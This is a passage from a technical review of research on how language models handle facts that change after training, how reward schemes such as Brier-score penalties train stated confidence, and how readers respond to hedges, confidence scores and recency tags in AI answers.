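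They took T5, a Google model with under a billion parameters, and trained it further on news from 2010 to 2018, with a million articles for each year. The model had to fill in names and dates that the researchers had blanked out. One version saw the year and another saw the same text without it. A third consisted of nine separate models, one for each year. The test used facts from Wikidata about jobs, teams, offices and the like, and scored each answer by its overlap in words with the correct one, from 0 to 100:

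| Version | Facts for 2010–2018 | Facts for 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| No dates | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| Nine yearly models | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| Year in front of the text | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The gains are small, but some of them come from correcting outdated answers. When asked who chaired the Federal Reserve in 2019, the dated version named Jerome Powell, who had taken over during the training period, while the undated version named Janet Yellen, his better-known predecessor. No version predicted the facts that changed after 2018. The dated version did better on later years because it retained facts that had stayed the same.

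Dhingra and colleagues took questions that each model had answered correctly for 2018 and asked them again for every year from 2019 to 2029. All the models became less confident in the 2018 answer as the year advanced. In the dated model, confidence fell faster for questions with several answers between 2010 and 2020 than for questions with only one. Software could use this drop in confidence to add a recency tag, though the researchers did not test this.

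The researchers also wrote 86 questions about the future, such as which city the Space Needle or the NBA All-Star Game would be in. The dated model's predictions were sensibly more uncertain for things that move every year than for landmarks, but after 2022 they became more uncertain for landmarks too. The undated model's predictions also ranked the groups correctly by uncertainty. Because there were so few questions, all written by the researchers, this is only weak evidence that dates improve calibration, and only for the first few years.

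Later work has mostly used dates differently, to stop a model from using knowledge it should not yet have. *TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trained separate models on two-year slices of text from 2013 to 2024. When a question carries a date, the system switches off every model whose slice ends after that date and combines the rest. This cut errors caused by later knowledge by up to 15%. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) uses two families of small models, ChronoGPT and DatedGPT, with a separate model for each year. The 26 ChronoGPT models have training text ending on December 31 of each year from 1999 to 2024.

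Such models suit the backtests that Qian and colleagues worried about, because an analyst can choose one whose training data ends before the period being tested. Their cutoff is also deliberately enforced, so it could be included in a recency tag with more confidence than usual. But a model whose training data ends in 2015 may still answer a question about 2020 as though nothing had changed.

Developers now label the training text of some large models, but they do it to speed up training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) adds each document's web address. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), a model trained with web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the performance of ordinary training on 100 billion. Detailed scores of a document's quality worked about as well, but coarse labels had no noticeable effect. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a large openly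 available model, lists labels for content type, language, domain and source, but not for date. A year alone may be too coarse to speed up training, in which case developers would have to add it for calibration alone.

Finding the right date is also a problem. Articles describe past and planned events as well as current ones, and only about 4% of the sentences in the news collection mentioned a year between 2010 and 2018. The problem is worse with web archives. Cheng and colleagues found that new editions of Common Crawl contain much old text, so the crawl date would often be years too late.

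Training a model on text marked with its date makes the model quicker to update. When Dhingra and colleagues added news from 2019, a model trained this way needed 10,000 further steps to match one trained from the start on all the years for 300,000 steps, and it forgot little of the older material. More frequent updates would leave fewer facts to tag as possibly outdated.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

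Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, software marks them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The usual mark is 1 or 0, with all the problems of an exam that ignores doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence *c* between 0 and 1 along with its answer and used the reward

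*z* − (*c* − *z*)²,

where *z* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They call the method RLCR. The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950 to grade forecasts. If the answer has a chance *q* of being right, the average penalty is

*q*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *q*)*c*² = (*c* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term does not depend on *c*, and the first term is smallest when *c* equals *q*, so the best report is the true probability. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 if the model reports 70%, 0.25 if it reports 50% and 0.30 if it reports 100%.

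Squaring the error is essential. If the penalty were just the distance between *c* and *z*, a claim with a 70% chance of being true would have an expected penalty of 0.30 at 100% confidence and 0.42 at 70% confidence. The model would therefore learn to assign 100% confidence to any claim that is more likely true than false.

The reward also needs the separate point for being correct. Otherwise, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero and receive no penalty. With the point included, an answer given with honest confidence *q* earns *q* − *q*(1 − *q*) = *q*² on average, so the most likely answer earns the most. Damani and colleagues show that this does not work with every penalty that rewards honesty. Under a logarithmic penalty, an answer given with an honest confidence of 50% would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero for a knowingly wrong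 answer.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question comes with eight paragraphs of text, and in two thirds of the cases the researchers had removed some or all of the relevant ones. They then tested it on new questions of the same kind and on six other datasets. The calibration error below is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after sorting answers into ten groups by confidence:

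| | Before training | Ordinary right-or-wrong reward | Confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA: calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Six other datasets: accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Six other datasets: calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Six other datasets: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

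On questions like those in training, the confidence reward removed nearly all of the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. Telling the ordinarily trained model to think about its uncertainty reduced the error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

The model's confidence scores are less useful for tagging an individual claim than one might expect from an error of 0.03. Its AUROC was only 0.69, so it often gave a wrong answer higher confidence than a right one.

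On the other datasets, stated confidence was still off by about 21 points, and Damani and colleagues say that error outside the training domain often remains high. One reason may be that HotpotQA mostly taught the model to notice whether the supplied paragraphs contained the answer, which is a different skill from judging whether it remembers a fact correctly. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a model trained with the same reward overstated its accuracy by 52.4 percentage points on NQOpen, a set of general-knowledge questions. Fine-tuning it on examples of better confidence before the reinforcement learning cut this calibration error to 30.9 points. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains a model to state its confidence both before and after reasoning, reports improvements on unfamiliar datasets but still finds calibration there difficult.

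### Telling the model how sure it must be

The squared-error reward is closely related to the penalty of Kalai and colleagues. Multiply their scores by 1 − *t*, so that a correct answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one costs *t*. This doesn't change when answering pays. Suppose that software shows an answer only if its stated confidence *c* is above *t*. Adding up the score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

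∫₀ᶜ (*z* − *t*) d*t* = *cz* − *c*²/2,

and twice this amount is exactly *z* − (*c* − *z*)². *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the reward in this way. Training on stated confidence thus amounts to training for every threshold at once, with software making the decision to answer afterwards.

The alternative is to put the confidence threshold in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. An early attempt failed because the model declined equally often whatever the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to a step in the common training algorithm GRPO. The algorithm compares several responses to the same question by subtracting their average reward from each response's reward and dividing by the spread of the rewards.

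Suppose a group has eight responses, six correct and two wrong. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9. But once the group's mean score is subtracted and the result is divided by the standard deviation, each correct response scores +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73 at both thresholds. The larger penalty therefore makes a difference only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these were rare.

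He and colleagues dropped the division. Without it, a few questions can dominate training, because the penalty grows without limit as the threshold *t* approaches 1. They therefore multiplied all rewards by (1 − *t*)ᵇ and gradually raised *b* from 0 to 1. This factor leaves the best decision unchanged because it scales gains and losses equally.

This partly worked. Averaged over eight tests, a model with 4 billion parameters abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Its accuracy at the highest threshold was still about nine points below what the prompt required.

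On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of obscure facts, the training brought the model hardly any closer to the target. When the model answered, its accuracy fell short of the threshold by 0.381 on average, compared with 0.389 for a model trained with the ordinary reward. An accuracy of zero would have given an average shortfall of 0.45, because the thresholds ran from 0 to 0.9. A larger model did little better. Both models seemed to decline more of these questions, but the answers they still gave were almost as unreliable as before. He et al. suggest that errors on such questions often come from missing knowledge, which leaves the model little basis for telling good answers from bad ones.

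### A confidence for each claim in a long answer

A single confidence score for a whole answer doesn't show which claims are doubtful. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) used a method called CURE to train models to attach a confidence score to each claim.

The model first reasons about the question, then lists its claims, each understandable on its own and given a confidence score. One example used to teach the format covers the Haymarket Riot of 1886. The claim that police killed two demonstrators at a factory the day before gets 0.4, because accounts differ on the number, and the claim that they killed several gets 0.95.

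Training has three stages:

1. The model learns the format from about 3,000 examples. Software checks each claim in them against web pages, and a larger model corrects the confidence to above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. Reinforcement learning then discourages claims that are irrelevant, impossible to check or missing from the model's own reasoning.
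2. The model writes four responses to each question, and the larger model corrects the confidence figures in the worst-calibrated one. Training teaches the first model to prefer the corrected version. Both versions make the same claims, so the preference is about confidence alone.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards correct claims. Each correct claim earns 0.4 points and each wrong one costs 0.6, so including a claim pays only if its chance of being right is above 60%. The reward does not touch the words and numbers that express confidence.

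When someone uses the finished model, software drops every claim with a confidence below 0.8, and the model writes an answer from the rest, with the confidence printed beside each claim.

Liu and Wang also tried to teach correctness and confidence together with a single reward like that of Damani and colleagues. The results were poor, with about 95% of the confidence figures ending up above 0.9. As the model's claims improved, high confidence was usually justified, and differences in reward between responses came mainly from what they claimed, so the reward did little to teach calibration.

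They tested CURE on Llama-3.1-8B. The rival for accuracy is L2RF, which trains for correct, detailed and relevant answers but not for confidence. The AUROC columns compare CURE's stated confidence with one computed from the untrained model's token probabilities:

| Test | Correct claims, L2RF | Correct claims, CURE | AUROC, untrained model | AUROC, CURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench (questions that tend to provoke invented answers) | 77.1% | 84.4% | 0.541 | 0.667 |
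| LongFact (open-ended questions) | 79.4% | 90.2% | 0.591 | 0.669 |
| Biography | 47.1% | 65.9% | 0.691 | 0.676 |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 39.9% in accuracy is a relative figure for the biographies, where the share of correct claims rose by 18.8 percentage points. The gain is still large, but about a third of the remaining claims in the biographies were wrong.

After training, the calibration error on the biographies rose from 0.124 to 0.189. Liu and Wang argue that the untrained model looked well calibrated only because it gave uniformly low confidence to answers that were mostly wrong, and that AUROC is the better measure. But the untrained model also scored slightly higher on AUROC.

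Removing doubtful claims also removes some true ones. Liu and Wang measured recall, the share of a reference list of facts that an answer covers, and describe CURE's recall as competitive with the untrained model's. They plot the recall lost at each threshold but don't give the numbers. Raising the threshold makes answers more accurate but less complete, as does a harsher penalty in the third stage.

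A rough calculation suggests that deleting uncertain claims could remove many right ones. Assume again that the scores of right and wrong claims follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.667, a threshold halfway between the peaks removes about 62% of the wrong claims and 38% of the right ones. An answer with 80 right claims and 20 wrong ones would lose about 30 right claims and 12 wrong ones, and its accuracy would rise from 80% to about 87%. If the software tagged these 42 claims instead of deleting them, the reader would keep the 30 right ones and could decide what to check.

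### When the answer key goes out of date

All of these rewards depend on an answer key. A model trained with the squared-error reward learns to report the chance that its answer matches the key. The key describes the world on a particular date, and the model stays fixed as the world changes after that.

Suppose a model is right about 90% of four-year offices when training ends and correctly reports 90%. With the rates of change worked out earlier for different kinds of fact, its accuracy then declines as follows, while its stated confidence stays where it was:

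| Time since the date of the answer key | Stated confidence | Accuracy, facts lasting 4 years on average | Accuracy, facts lasting 20 years on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 6 months | 90% | 79% | 88% |
| 18 months | 90% | 62% | 83% |
| 3 years | 90% | 43% | 77% |

The model is perfectly calibrated on the day training ends and overconfident by 28 points about these offices 18 months later. This problem differs from RLCR's trouble with unfamiliar datasets. A model may be able to detect that its recall is weak on an obscure question, but nothing inside it changes when the Pope dies after training ends.

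Training with an old answer key can teach a model to state outdated answers confidently. TriviaQA dates from 2017, so if the answer to one of its questions has changed since then, a model earns the point for the old answer and not for the current one.

Checking a model's claims against sources newer than its training data should help it learn which claims may be outdated. CURE does this more or less by accident. Llama-3.1's training data ends in December 2023, and Liu and Wang checked its claims against web pages retrieved during CURE training, presumably well over a year later. A claim that had gone out of date by then could count as unsupported, which would lower the corrected confidence. The model may therefore have learned to be less sure about who holds an office or a record than about where someone was born. The study does not report results for changed facts separately, so it is unclear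 whether this happened.

Even then, the model would learn confidence levels that suit only one gap between the end of its knowledge and the date of the question. Suppose a model learns from an answer key 18 months newer than its knowledge and correctly reports 62% confidence for the four-year offices. Three years after its knowledge ends, the right figure is 43%, so a model that still reports 62% is overconfident by 19 points. Without the newer key, it would have been overconfident by 47 points.

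Damani and colleagues, He and colleagues, and Liu and Wang report no separate tests of facts that changed after training. Dhingra and colleagues tested later years, but on a small model that predates today's assistants, and with the limits described above. Elbadry and colleagues trained their drift probe on facts that had changed after the cutoff, but the probe reads a model's activity and does not train the model to say anything different. *Split the Labor* (2026) provides indirect evidence from a forecasting task. Its researchers fitted a standard confidence correction on earlier data and applied it to later data, where the frequency of outcomes had changed. The correction made the forecasts slightly worse, though they tried only one method.

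A more direct approach would be to state the current date in the prompt, vary that date during training and grade each response against the correct answer for that date. Wikidata's dated lists of office-holders would supply these answers. The model could then learn how much to lower its confidence based on the kind of fact and the time since its cutoff. The test would need facts that were absent from training, because otherwise the model could memorise the new names. So far, a model whose knowledge ends in mid-2024 could train only on gaps of up to about two years, but the yearly ChronoGPT models would allow an experiment with gaps of a decade or more.

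Software can apply a cruder correction without any training, by multiplying the model's stated confidence by the share of facts of that kind that should still be true. This assumes the stated confidence was right when the answer key was new.

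## What hedging words convey and how readers respond

CURE prints a number beside each claim, but most assistants express doubt in words such as "probably" or "I'm not sure". These words help only if a model uses them for claims that are less certain and readers treat those claims differently. Models often hedge so loosely that a reader can infer little more than that the model is less sure than usual. Readers do respond to hedges, but there is little evidence outside artificial games that hedges help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

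### Whether a hedge keeps its meaning

A model's "probably" need not mean what a person's does. If a model always wrote "probably" when it was 90% sure and "perhaps" when it was 60% sure, a reader or a program could learn the code. Liu and Cohan, in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models have such a code. They define a hedge's marker internal confidence as the model's average confidence in the sentences that contain it:

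MIC(*E*) = (1/*S*) Σ conf(*s*),

where the sum runs over the *S* sentences *s* that contain the hedge *E*. To estimate conf(*s*), they put the same question to the model several more times and had another model count how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. If 10% did, the confidence is 0.9. A model that wrote "probably" in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 would have a value of 0.7 for "probably".

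They collected answers from 13 models on 11 datasets, prompting the models to answer briefly and to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. The analysis covers hedges that a model used at least ten times and treats the absence of a hedge as a separate marker.

The values were fairly steady within a dataset. When Liu and Cohan estimated them on one part of a dataset and applied them to another, the values differed from the model's actual confidence by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, depending on the model. When the values came from a different dataset, the average error was 0.12 to 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. If its "probably" stood for a confidence of 0.80 on one subject, a sentence using that word on another subject could easily have a confidence near 0.54.

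The confidence a hedge expresses varies partly with the difficulty of the subject. For several models, the same hedge went with higher confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate. "Perhaps" can therefore express more confidence on an easy subject than on a hard one.

The values of different hedges are also close together, with a standard deviation within a dataset of only 8% to 29% of their mean. This makes some of the low errors less impressive. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error on unfamiliar datasets was only 0.12, but its hedges had such similar values that a low error was easy to achieve.

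A reader could still learn something if the hedges at least kept the same order, with "probably" always above "perhaps". At first sight they do. The last two columns below give the correlation between a model's ranking of its markers on one dataset and on another, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

| Model | Average miss, same dataset | Average miss, other dataset | Order preserved, counting unhedged sentences | Order preserved, hedges only |
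|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

Most of the correlation comes from unhedged sentences, and it falls sharply without them for every model in the table except Qwen3-1.7B. A program that checks a model's prose for signs of doubt can therefore rely on whether a sentence is hedged, but for most models it can't rely on the difference between "probably" and "perhaps".

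Prompting for better hedging didn't help. Liu and Cohan told the four models they tested that they had good insight into their own uncertainty, a prompt that had brought hedges closer to human usage in earlier work. In all four models, the hedges' values moved even closer together. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread fell from 29% of the mean to 13%.

*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* reached much the same result using a different measure, the share of correct answers among those with a given hedge. That share stayed stable on new questions from the same dataset but became inconsistent on other datasets. Since this study measured accuracy and the other measured confidence, the instability is unlikely to come from either study's choice of measure. A developer who wanted to publish a key to hedging words, such as "probably means 70%", would need a separate one for each model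 and subject. Cochinescu's fixed table of wordings avoids this problem.

In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) studied the tone of whole passages instead of single words. They had people rate the assertiveness of 800 texts and trained GPT-4o to predict the ratings, which it did with less than half the error of previous tools. They then scored explanations that a model had written while judging whether political statements were true. The assertiveness people perceived in an explanation was only weakly related to the model's certainty, and the wording still sounded too sure when that certainty was low.

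In that study, the model gave a certainty score along with its explanation, and the researchers then adjusted the score to fit known answers. A model could therefore give a low score and still write a firmly worded paragraph, much as GPT-5.4-mini wrote plain statements and reported low confidence only when asked.

### How strongly readers react to hedges

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, using 49 different prompts. Only about 5% of answers expressed any confidence or doubt when the prompt didn't ask for it. When the prompt did ask, about 65% of answers expressed one or the other, and more expressed certainty than doubt. The wording gave some indication of accuracy, since answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time and those that expressed doubt were right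 32% of the time. Guessing would have scored 25%.

Zhou and colleagues traced language models' reluctance to hedge to training on people's preferences. They tested a public reward model, the kind of program that scores answers during this training. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements of certainty 0.82 and statements of doubt −1.86. Newer language models hedge more often, though at very different rates.

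The researchers invented an assistant called Marvin and showed 25 Americans the start of its replies to 106 questions about obscure capital cities. A reply might begin "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure, maybe it's", with the answer left out. Participants chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when it sounded certain, and chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time when it sounded unsure.

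An effect that large is unlikely in ordinary use. The participants saw no answer, so they had only the hedge to judge by, and looking something up took no actual effort. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) used a more realistic task in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most participants also saw an AI's answer, adapted from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and everyone could search the web. Four of the AI's eight answers were wrong.

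Two groups saw hedges on half of the answers. For one group the hedge was in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for the other it was impersonal, as in "There is uncertainty, but it seems like":

| Group | People | Final answer matched the AI's | Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not see the AI's answers | 114 | 58.4% | not asked |
| AI without hedges | 104 | 80.9% | 3.95 |
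| AI with first-person hedges | 92 | 74.8% | 3.66 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 94 | 77.6% | 3.80 |

First-person hedges lowered agreement by about six percentage points. Impersonal hedges lowered it by less, and that drop was not statistically significant. Within the impersonal group, however, people agreed with 70.9% of hedged answers and 84.7% of unhedged ones, a significant difference. The difference between hedged and unhedged answers was smaller in the first-person group and not significant.

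*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a survey of how people and models communicate doubt, argues that models should to some degree imitate how people do it. The results for first-person hedges fit that argument, but they are weak evidence for one wording over the other because the two hedged groups differed by only three points in overall agreement.

### Less trust or better judgement

A fall in agreement is good only if it happens mostly on wrong answers. Let *r* be the share of the AI's answers that are right, *a* the rate at which readers agree with its right answers, and *b* the rate at which they agree with its wrong ones. On a yes-or-no question, a reader who rejects a wrong answer gets the question right, so the reader's accuracy is

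*ra* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *b*).

Suppose a hedge makes readers agree with the AI less often, by the same amount *d* whether the AI is right or wrong. If the AI is right a fraction *r* of the time, readers' accuracy changes by (1 − 2*r*)*d*. When half of the AI's answers are right, this is zero, so general distrust doesn't affect accuracy. When 90% are right, a 10-point drop in agreement lowers accuracy by 8 points. Experiments usually use an AI that is wrong half the time because this yields enough errors to study, but they therefore miss the accuracy that readers lose by distrusting an AI that is usually right.

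In the medical experiment, people who saw first-person hedges gave more correct answers than people who saw none. Half of the AI's answers were right, so accuracy would not have risen if the hedges had reduced agreement with right and wrong answers equally. They must have reduced agreement with the wrong answers more.

Kim, Liao and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so readers can't have used them to tell which answers were wrong. More likely, the hedges made people think again or look something up, and checking overturns wrong answers more often than right ones. A hedge can therefore help even if it carries no information, as long as the reader has a way to check. But a right answer is as likely to get a random hedge as a wrong one, so with an assistant that is usually right, most of the checking would be wasted.

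A later experiment with a similar design found no gain. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 American participants eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. There were four groups of 48 people. One group saw no tags. The second saw a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, and the third saw a diagram of the argument with a score for each step. The fourth saw the answer with the model's less certain words shaded red. The first three columns of figures come from the study, and the last applies the formula above to an AI that is right 90% of the time:

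| Tag | Agreement with right answers | Agreement with wrong answers | Readers' accuracy | Estimated accuracy if the AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 79% |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 73% |
| A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 79% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 84% |

A useful tag would widen the gap between the first two columns. Without tags the gap was 31 points, and none of the three tags widened it noticeably. The differences in accuracy were not significant either. Shaded words significantly raised overall agreement, from 67.4% to 73.0%, but did so for both right and wrong answers.

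The last column assumes that readers would agree with a more accurate assistant at the same rates, which they might not. With such an assistant, shading could appear to work simply because it makes people agree more often. Someone who accepted every answer would do better still, at 90%.

The tags may have failed because their scores were poor. The single score and the step scores came from the model's own reports, the shading came from its token probabilities, and the researchers deliberately did not select answers on which the scores worked well. The tags also had less to improve because the participants were already fairly wary. Nearly all had a university degree, and many said they checked AI answers anyway. With 48 people in each group, the study could also have missed a small effect.

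Readers can use accurate tags very well. In a second version of the Marvin game, 25 new participants played 50 rounds in which Marvin sounded certain whenever it was right and unsure whenever it was wrong. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored zero. The participants made the correct choice 97% of the time. This figure is slightly inflated because Zhou and colleagues excluded the worst-performing fifth of the players to keep out people who weren't trying. The result suggests that inaccurate tags are a bigger obstacle than readers' inability to use them.

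### Phrases, numbers, highlights and links

According to research that Ghafouri and colleagues review, people usually prefer to express uncertainty in words, but they translate the same word into different probabilities depending on the context and what they know about the subject. Numbers remove this ambiguity, but some participants who saw uncertainty scores complained that they couldn't tell where the scores came from, and others noticed that the scores did not always match the quality of the answers.

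Intermediate levels of doubt are hard to convey in either form. In the first Marvin game, some participants relied on phrases that fell between certainty and doubt, while others did not. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages (2025)* cites an experiment in which medium uncertainty increased trust. Readers may take a moderate admission of doubt as a sign of honesty. If so, a "60% likely" tag could make a doubtful claim more persuasive.

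These experiments don't settle whether words or numbers work better. The Marvin game and the medical experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues used only words, while Villavicencio and colleagues used only scores and shading. A fair comparison would show the same answer with the same level of confidence, expressed in words and in numbers.

More detailed tags can discourage checking. People who saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument opened the AI's links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no tags. They searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34%. The two groups agreed with the AI about equally often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people who saw the diagram used it as a substitute for outside evidence. This would be a serious drawback for outdated facts, which only outside evidence can correct.

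The three displays also differed in appearance and in how the researchers computed the scores, so the lower rate of checking may come from the argument diagram rather than from the level of detail. Some participants used the shading of individual words to decide where to look more closely, but others found it distracting and called it "visual noise".

The evidence favors links to sources over explanations. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* found that explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers. When the AI supplied sources, participants relied less on its wrong answers. However, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a review of earlier experiments, notes that citations can increase trust even when they support the claim only weakly. A source tag probably helps most when it leads to a page the reader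 opens. A label such as "source: model memory" shows that there is no page to open, but none of these experiments tested such labels.

### Deciding what to check in a long answer

Readers of a long answer have to choose which claims to check. To help them, Mei, Liu and colleagues (*U-Lens*, 2026) built a program that lists the doubtful claims in an answer, ranks them, and explains what might be wrong with each and how to check it. For example, it might suggest that the model has mixed up two locations, and recommend a question to ask or a page to read.

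Eighteen people used U-Lens on one long answer and a simpler display on another. The simpler display labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. In both cases participants had to spend exactly five checks and then write a note for a colleague about what they had found:

| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on claims without errors, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
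| Correct judgements about the checked claims | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the final note (0 to 5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 5.56 | 3.94 |

All of these differences are significant except the one in correct judgements. U-Lens clearly reduced wasted effort, but the experiment is too small to show that people reached more accurate conclusions. Both displays contained confidence tags, so the experiment also can't show what either display adds to an untagged answer.

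Checking can also be hard. With U-Lens, nearly all of the claims that participants checked contained an error, yet they still judged more than a quarter of the claims incorrectly. The medical experiments suggest the same difficulty. One participant reported searching the web carefully and being very confident in the answers, but got half of them wrong. The earlier calculation, which assumes that a reader checks every tagged claim and always finds the truth, is therefore a best case.

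The explanations seem to have been the most useful part. Seventeen of the 18 participants said the cards helped them see what was in doubt about a claim, and ten said the program helped them work out what to ask or look for. Eight said the cards had too much text or were repetitive. A short reason may be enough for a simple fact such as a date, while an unfamiliar subject may need more explanation.

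### How readers treat unmarked text

Tagging some claims can change how readers see the others. The clearest sign of this comes from the first Marvin game, where participants relied on plain statements such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements of certainty. Zhou and colleagues conclude that readers interpret the absence of a hedge as confidence. But models often produce plain statements even when their confidence is low, so readers may overestimate that confidence.

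In the medical experiment, hedging some answers may have made the others look safer. People in the impersonal group agreed with 84.7% of the answers without a hedge, compared with 80.9% in the group that never saw hedges. The researchers did not report a test of this difference, and the first-person group showed no similar increase, agreeing with 79.5% of unhedged answers.

In interviews about reading long answers, one user of U-Lens said they had not read the unmarked text very carefully. Another said of an error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". A third instead spent extra time looking for problems that the program had missed. The study did not count how many errors the participants overlooked in unmarked text.

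Tagging may therefore make the errors it misses more harmful than they would have been with no tags. In the earlier example, the tags missed 4 of 20 outdated claims. Suppose readers without tags would check 20% of claims and find every error among those they checked. They would believe 16 of the 20 outdated claims. With tags, a reader who checks all the tagged claims and none of the others would believe only the 4 missed ones. But if the tags caught only 3 of the 20 outdated claims, the same reader would believe 17, one more than without tags.

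### Whether readers stop noticing warnings

Many assistants display a standing notice that they can make mistakes. People may stop reading it over time, but these experiments are too short to show whether they do. *Fakes of Varying Shades (2024)* tested the same warning on every answer, but participants saw only 18 answers in a single session. A daily user would see more than that within days.

A related worry is that false alarms will teach people to ignore tags. Zhou and colleagues tested something close to this in two further versions of the Marvin game, each with 25 new players and 50 rounds. In one, Marvin sounded unsure about five correct answers during the first 20 rounds. In the other, it sounded certain about five wrong ones. In both versions, Marvin's words matched its accuracy perfectly for the last 30 rounds:

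| Marvin's early mistakes | Correct choices, early rounds | Correct choices, later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure when right | 66% | 98% |
| Certain when wrong | 76% | 86% |

False alarms did no lasting harm. After the first 20 rounds, players who had seen them used the hedges as well as people who had never seen a mistaken hedge. Confident errors affected players for longer, and those who had seen them still chose wrongly in about one later round in seven. They also responded slightly less to hedges, relying on 9% of Marvin's unsure answers, compared with 3% in the first game. Errors in one kind of tag can therefore weaken readers' response to another kind.

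Zhou and colleagues say players relied too much on Marvin's confident answers in the early rounds. Players relied on 81% of them, although only 66% were correct. This criticism is partly unfair, because at those odds relying on a confident answer earned about a third of a point on average, while looking it up earned nothing. A player who could not tell right answers from wrong ones did best by relying on all of them. The slow recovery afterwards is better evidence of harm.

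The result on false alarms is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. Players learned after every round whether the answer was right, so they could quickly see that the hedges had become reliable. False alarms were also rare. If most tags are false alarms, as in the earlier example of stable subjects, a reader has much less reason to keep checking the tagged claims.

### What this means for dates

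No published experiment appears to have tested how readers respond to recency tags. All the reader experiments described above concern confidence, general warnings, explanations or sources.

If readers take a plain statement as certain, they will probably also take an undated one as current, and so have no reason to check "The Pope is Francis." Dating only some claims could make the undated ones seem more current than they are. Experience with U-Lens suggests that a specific reason is more useful than a bare warning. "Check whether there has been an election since" tells readers what to search for, so they don't have to work it out from "as of mid-2024."

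The size of the effect does not carry over to dates, because a date gives the reader different information. A reader who sees "I'm not sure" is told that the answer may be wrong, while one who sees "As of mid-2024" is told when it was right and has to judge how likely it is to have changed. Readers who don't know how long a kind of fact usually lasts may treat a date on a short-lived fact the same as one on a long-lived fact.

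However, readers often know things that the model cannot. Someone who sees "as of mid-2024" beside the name of the Pope may remember a conclave in 2025. A high confidence score would not remind them of it. For outdated facts, a date could therefore work better than any of the tags tested so far.

A date might also make a claim more convincing, because a precise detail can look like a sign of careful research. The evidence for this is mixed. Citations can raise trust even when they offer weak support. But when Mei and colleagues asked 12 people to mark doubtful passages in long answers, very specific details often made them suspicious.

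Readers would also find it harder to learn how much a date matters. Marvin's players saw the right answer after every round, but someone who asks an assistant who chairs a company may never find out that the name it gave was out of date.

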